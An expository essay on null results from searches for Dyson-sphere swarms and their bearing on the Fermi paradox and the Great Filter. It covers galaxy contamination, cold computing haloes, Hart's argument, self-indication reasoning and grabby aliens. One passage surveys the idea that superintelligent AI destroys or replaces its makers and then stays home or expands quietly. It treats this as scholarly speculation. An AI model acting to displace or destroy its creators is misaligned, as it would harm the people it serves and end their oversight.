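Suazo and colleagues had considered background galaxies in 2024 and expected them to explain only about two candidates. They counted about 15,000 galaxies per steradian with suitable mid-infrared colours, and assumed that a galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds of a star could contaminate it. A steradian contains 4.25×10¹⁰ square arcseconds, so the chance for any one star is

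$$15{,}000\times\frac{\pi\,(3.25)^2}{4.25\times10^{10}}\approx 1.2\times10^{-5}$$

They multiplied this by the roughly 200,000 stars with good detections at 12 and 22 micrometres, which gives about two cases. But this assumes that all those stars were bright enough for WISE to detect on their own. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some may have been detected only because a galaxy behind them added its light. The calculation also left out the stars that had no detection.

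Using all five million stars instead gives about 60 cases. This is too many, because many of the 15,000 galaxies are also visible at shorter wavelengths. Such a galaxy would have appeared in optical images or spoiled the fit to a Dyson-sphere model, and the search would have rejected the star. The right number depends on how many galaxies are faint in visible light and bright in the mid-infrared, which nobody has measured at the brightness of these candidates.

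Known hot DOGs are too rare to account for all seven. In 2024 Ren and colleagues argued that they were common enough, but overstated their density by a factor of 3,600 through a unit error. They started from one per 31 square degrees, which is 9×10⁻⁶ per square *arcminute*, but gave it as 9×10⁻⁶ per square arcsecond. At the correct density, fewer than one of the five million stars should have a hot DOG within 3.25 arcseconds. Zackrisson and colleagues calculate that seven cases would require at least 0.5 per square degree, about 17 times the known density.

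However, that density covers only bright hot DOGs. Most of the candidates are about one magnitude fainter at 12 micrometres, and galaxies that faint could plausibly be ten times as common. Other kinds of galaxy can also contribute, as E's starburst shows. Background galaxies could therefore explain all seven candidates, but this is not yet proven.

### Thin swarms and cold ones

The 2024 search selected stars using models of swarms that block at least 10% of a star's light, so it provides little evidence about thinner swarms. It could also have discarded a real swarm. For instance, one with pieces large enough to make its star flicker would have looked like a variable young star, which the search rejected.

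Swarms colder than about 100 K are even harder for WISE to detect, because they emit mostly at longer wavelengths. The nearby M dwarf GJ 581 has a debris disk at 30 to 50 K that gives off about a ten-thousandth as much light as the star, and WISE can't detect it. WISE would also miss a cold swarm of the same power.

Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, argues for looking far from stars for civilizations that mainly run computers. Computing can take less energy at low temperatures, and equipment far from a star gets cold without refrigeration. He proposes haloes of computing structures at about 5 to 28 K, named after Vyacheslav Slysh, who in 1985 suggested searching for cold Dyson spheres. Around a Sun-like star, they would orbit at roughly 100 to 3,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Around a small M dwarf, the warmest part could be closer to the star than Jupiter is to the Sun.

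Such a halo would emit its heat at far-infrared and submillimetre wavelengths, and being cold would not by itself make it faint. For the same power, a halo at 10 K would be 14 times brighter at 0.87 millimetres than one at 30 K. Garrett estimates that existing surveys of nearby stars could detect haloes using around 10²⁰ watts, which is about six million times humanity's power use but less than a millionth of the Sun's output.

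The main objection is the amount of material needed. A radiator at 12 K needs about 425 square metres for every watt, compared with about a thousandth of a square metre at 300 K. Garrett replies that a long-lived civilization might care more about saving energy than mass, and that very thin panels built from comets and other small bodies would keep the amount of material manageable at detectable power levels. Nobody knows whether saving energy or saving mass would matter more to a real civilization.

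Cold dust would also be a problem for this search, since natural debris disks can have similar temperatures. But small dust grains radiate less efficiently at long wavelengths than large panels would, so the dust's light should fade faster towards millimetre wavelengths.

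## What does the absence say about the Fermi paradox and the Great Filter?

The absence makes it more likely that civilizations which fill a galaxy and use much of its light are extremely rare or don't exist, but we can learn very little from it about why. The galaxies would look the same whether intelligent life hardly ever arises or arises often and dies out before it spreads. Civilizations could also be common but live in ways that the searches would miss.

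### Why a galaxy should be empty or full

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 where everybody was. In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, the astrophysicist Michael Hart (1975) started from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. He estimated that a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need about nine times its own weight in nuclear fuel. If settlers travelled at that speed to the 100 nearest stars, and their colonies later sent out ships of their own, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if the colonies paused between voyages. The Galaxy is around 10 billion years old, so settlers who set out more than two million years ago should be here by now.

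Hart argued that a lack of interest in coming here could explain the absence of aliens only if it applied to every civilization at every stage of its history. A people devoted to contemplation might lose interest in it after a thousand years, and their neighbours might never have shared it. Wright and colleagues call the assumption of such uniformity the "monocultural fallacy". They add that a species living around many stars couldn't keep a single culture, because its colonies would change faster than messages could travel between them.

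Expansion does not require fast ships either. In the deliberately slow model that Wright and colleagues use, ships travel at 30 kilometres per second, each colony launches one every 10,000 years, and technology never improves. Stars drift past one another at similar speeds, which keeps bringing new stars within reach, and the colonies fill the galaxy in 100 million to a billion years. That is 1 to 10% of a typical galaxy's age, so we should find few galaxies that are only partly settled.

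Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, call Hart's conclusion flawed because astronomers have barely searched for probes or traces of past visits. By their estimate, a civilization travelling at a tenth of light speed could have crossed the Galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. The lack of searching is a fair objection to relying on Fact A, but it is much weaker against the galaxy searches, which do not depend on anyone having come here.

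### What other galaxies add

If settlers had filled the Milky Way a billion years ago, they would probably have taken the Earth too, and humans would never have evolved. A species that evolves on its own will therefore nearly always find its own galaxy unfilled, however common expansion is elsewhere. Settlers in another galaxy would not have stopped us from evolving, so other galaxies each provide a roughly independent test of Hart's argument.

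Wright and colleagues describe how James Annis, who made the 1999 search for dimmed galaxies, used this idea to estimate how long such civilizations take to appear. Their absence from the Milky Way and two of its neighbours, Andromeda and M33, suggested about 7 billion years. Including his other galaxies raised the estimate to as much as hundreds of billions of years. The calculation assumes that civilizations have always been equally likely to arise, but Annis himself noted that gamma-ray bursts, which are brief and very powerful stellar explosions, were more frequent in the past and might have kept wiping out life on land. If so, expansion might only now be becoming possible in every galaxy.

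In *Re: Possible solution to Fermi's Paradox?* (Hanson 1999), the economist Robin Hanson accepted that gamma-ray bursts could be part of the explanation, but not all of it. A typical burst would be about a tenth as intense as sunlight for a few seconds, which would not directly harm life underwater or on the far side of a planet. He argued that if bursts were the only obstacle, civilizations expanding at a tenth of light speed would already have colonized most of the universe.

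If other galaxies are empty too, either humanity is practically alone or Hart's argument is flawed, perhaps because settling other stars is much harder than it looks. Wright and colleagues point out that a flaw of this kind would be encouraging for searches within the Milky Way, which could then hold many civilizations that never left their own planetary systems.

### The Great Filter

A year earlier, *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) had given the problem its best-known form. It lists the steps from dead matter to a civilization that expands visibly across space, including a suitable star system, the first reproducing molecules, complex cells, sex, animals with many cells, and tool users with big brains. Humanity has completed every step except the expansion. Since nothing among the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have completed them all, at least one step must be extremely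 improbable. We may have a long future if all the hard steps are behind us, but if the earlier steps were easy, something probably stops nearly every civilization like ours.

The history of life on Earth gives only limited help in finding the hard steps. Hanson compares them to five locks that a burglar must open by trial and error within an hour. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. He nearly always fails, but when he succeeds, the locks take an average of 0.0096, 0.075, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours. The 100-hour lock takes no longer on average than the 10-hour one because these averages include only attempts that finished within the hour. Similarly, a long delay in the fossil record can show that a step was hard, but not how hard it was.

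In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) concludes that we should hope to find no life on Mars. If life began independently on two planets around the same star, its origin can't be very improbable, and the filter is more likely to be ahead of us. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news than microbes, since they would rule out more of the early steps as the filter. Intelligent life on Earth is no evidence that it arises easily, because all observers live on a planet where it arose.

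A late filter would have to stop virtually every civilization, because it takes only one to start colonizing. Bostrom argues that asteroid impacts are a poor candidate because some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them. Societies that collapse and recover within a few thousand years wouldn't explain the absence either, since many planets are billions of years older than ours. He thinks the most likely kind of late filter is a technology that almost every civilization discovers and that destroys nearly all of them.

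### What the null result does to the odds

To see how the absence affects these explanations, suppose we start with made-up probabilities of 40% that civilizations like ours are rare and 20% for each of three ways they could be common, and a perfect search then finds nothing.

| Hypothesis | Before the search | After a perfect null | After also applying the self-indication assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
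| Civilizations at our stage are rare | 40% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Common, but they die early | 20% | 25% | about 50% |
| Common and visible | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Common but invisible | 20% | 25% | about 50% |

The null result eliminates the third hypothesis, so we divide the probabilities of the others by the remaining 80% to make them add up to 100% again. This strengthens the case for some kind of filter, because the combined probability of "rare" and "die early" rises from 60% to 75%. But "rare" is still twice as likely as "die early", because both predicted that we would see nothing.

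Real searches are imperfect. If they had only a 50% chance of finding visible civilizations, the figures would be 44% for "rare", 22% each for "die early" and "invisible", and 11% for visible civilizations. Now suppose that half of the original 50% for "rare" came from the idea that life hardly ever begins. If the discovery of life on Mars ruled that out, "rare", "die early" and "invisible" would each have a probability of one third, and an early filter would no longer be more likely than a late one.

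The conclusion depends heavily on the starting probabilities. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that most people assign too little probability to civilizations being rare. In its example, a civilization arises only after nine steps, each with a 10% chance of success. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilizations and almost no chance of being empty. If each chance could instead be anything from 0 to 20%, the average would still be 100 civilizations, but about 21% of such galaxies would be empty, because a few very small chances are enough to bring the expected number of civilizations below one.

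"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses an estimate of how often life begins that spans more than 200 orders of magnitude. With ranges based on current science, it puts the chance that we are alone at 53 to 99.6% for the Galaxy and 39 to 85% for the observable universe. An empty sky should therefore not surprise us, and we don't need a special mechanism to explain it. The percentages depend heavily on how much weight one gives the lowest estimates of how often life begins, and nobody can yet test those estimates.

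### Reasoning from our own existence

The last column of the table uses the self-indication assumption, which treats our own existence as evidence by giving more weight to possible worlds with more observers in our position. The "common" hypotheses have 1,000 times as many civilizations at our stage as the "rare" one, so the assumption multiplies their probabilities by 1,000 relative to the rare one's. This makes a late filter 500 times as likely as an early one.

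Katja Grace made this argument for a late filter in *SIA doomsday* (2010). Hanson accepted it in *Very Bad News* and raised his estimate of the risk to humanity. The shift from an early filter to a late one comes entirely from the assumption, not from telescope observations, so someone who rejects the assumption has no reason to make this shift.

*SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's model leaves out time. We know roughly how old the Galaxy is, and the number of civilizations at our stage depends on when they arise. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, argue that advanced civilizations might run enormous numbers of simulations containing people with experiences like ours. The self-indication assumption would then favour worlds with many such simulations. Because those worlds need civilizations that survive long enough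 to run them, the assumption would no longer clearly support a late filter.

### Would civilizations destroy themselves?

Lacki draws a gloomier conclusion from the missing galaxies, which he calls "Cosmic Pessimism". He argues that we are alone, that our long-term chances of survival are slim, and that even if we survive, our history will be troubled. The galaxy searches support the claim that we are alone, but he expects disaster for a separate reason. The tiny antennas that could shroud a galaxy would be much easier to build around a planet or within the solar system, and within a few centuries they could cause environmental catastrophes far worse than today's. This may be a real danger, but the missing galaxies are little evidence for it. If life is rare enough to explain their absence, we don't also need to suppose that civilizations destroy themselves.

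In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?*, Garrett (2024) proposes artificial intelligence as the late filter. He suggests that civilizations develop superintelligent AI before they can live securely on more than one planet, and typically last less than 200 years as technical civilizations. Hanson and Grace had both answered this kind of proposal in November 2010, arguing that an AI that replaced its makers could expand and use energy as they might have done, so it would be visible too. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, an essay about "unfriendly" AI, adds that the more likely we think it is that such AIs expand, the less they can explain the absence. The absence of visible AIs doesn't show that AI is safe for us, because if civilizations are rare, there would be few AIs to see, however dangerous each one was.

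The reply also leaves open the possibility that an AI destroys its makers and then stays in its own planetary system, perhaps because its goals need nothing beyond it. For this to be the filter, almost every such AI would have to stay, so Hart's objection to explanations based on what aliens want applies again. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that AIs might instead expand quietly. They might send out probes and archives to preserve life or knowledge, which wouldn't require capturing a galaxy's light, so waste-heat searches would miss them.

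### Civilizations that stop growing

Quiet expansion is one version of the broader idea that civilizations never use enough energy for us to notice. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, argue that Kardashev's types mark the most starlight a civilization could use and do not predict how much it will use. Growth in humanity's energy use has already slowed to about 2% a year, from the 7% assumed in an early forecast, and could fall to zero. They compare ten scenarios for humanity in a thousand years. In several, people have spread through much of the solar system, but only one exceeds Type I, and its 10²⁵ joules a year is less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

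The usual reply is that some group would keep growing. Hanson argues that if groups can make different choices, those that expand and reproduce will eventually outnumber the rest. Stopping this everywhere would take something like a government that controlled reproduction and the spread of ideas. Bostrom adds that a civilization that stayed at home could decide to expand 50,000 years later, a delay too short to matter.

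This is a strong reply to the idea that no civilization spreads through its galaxy, but a weaker one to the idea that none uses most of its galaxy's light. A single group of settlers can start colonizing a galaxy, but a single colony that uses a lot of energy changes the light of only one star. Heavy energy use is visible from another galaxy only if enough colonies adopt it to capture at least a few percent of the starlight. Competition might bring this about over millions of years, but it might not if each colony can live comfortably on its own star's light. Wright and colleagues accept that a galaxy full of sustainable civilizations might give off very little waste heat.

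### Swarms that fall apart

Swarms might also be too fragile to last. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates that once a swarm's guidance fails and its orbits become disordered, a typical collector will be hit after roughly one orbital period divided by the covering fraction. For a swarm with one-year orbits that covers 10% of its star, this is about ten years. The fragments hit other collectors and can quickly break up the whole swarm. Keeping the orbits orderly delays this, but the gravity of planets or a companion star can make the orbits cross within millions of years.

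This is a good explanation for why we see no abandoned swarms. It is less convincing for inhabited ones, whose owners could steer the collectors and replace broken pieces. Breaking a collector apart also increases its total surface area, so the debris could keep absorbing starlight and glowing in the infrared until the finest dust was gone. Astronomers would probably mistake that glow for an ordinary debris disk.

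### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2016), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that advanced civilizations are waiting for the universe to cool. Computing takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible could do about 10³⁰ times more with the same resources by saving them for the very distant future. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot weather.

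Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply that this gain depends on dumping a computer's entropy into the cosmic background. Today's universe contains huge amounts of matter that is far from maximum entropy and could absorb it instead. One bit of that unused capacity can erase one bit of error at any temperature, so waiting would not let a civilization erase more errors with it. Even a civilization that preferred to wait would have a reason to act now, because stars are radiating away energy it could save. Proponents of the hypothesis therefore have to explain why such a civilization would leave the stars burning.

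### Expansion at nearly the speed of light

The physicist S. Jay Olson has modelled civilizations that expand between galaxies at close to the speed of light. We would see them only shortly before they arrived. If one starts at distance D and travels at speed v, the warning time is

$$t_{\rm warning}=\frac{D}{v}-\frac{D}{c}$$

where c is the speed of light. From 100 million light years away, settlers travelling at half the speed of light would arrive 100 million years after their first light. At 99% of light speed, they would arrive after only about a million.

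Fast expansion also reduces how many civilizations we should expect to see. After a time t, light from a new civilization has filled a sphere of radius ct, and its settlers, spreading at speed v, have filled one of radius vt. We can see them without having been overrun only if we are between the two surfaces. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, that region makes up 1 − (v/c)³ of the larger sphere. The share is 88% at half the speed of light and 3% at 99%.

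The main objection, from a commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, is that if such civilizations were common, they would soon leave little room for new ones, so most species that saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier than us. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) replies that we do seem to be early. If life has to pass several hard steps and some planets stay habitable for a very long time, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless something prevents it. Expanding civilizations could do so by taking the planets first.

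In their model, such civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. But the model's high expansion speed is based partly on the fact that we don't see them, so that fact can't also count as a successful prediction. The explanation also works only if the civilizations keep spreading from galaxy to galaxy. A civilization that filled its own galaxy and stayed there could be visible for billions of years, and waste-heat searches are a much better test of that possibility.
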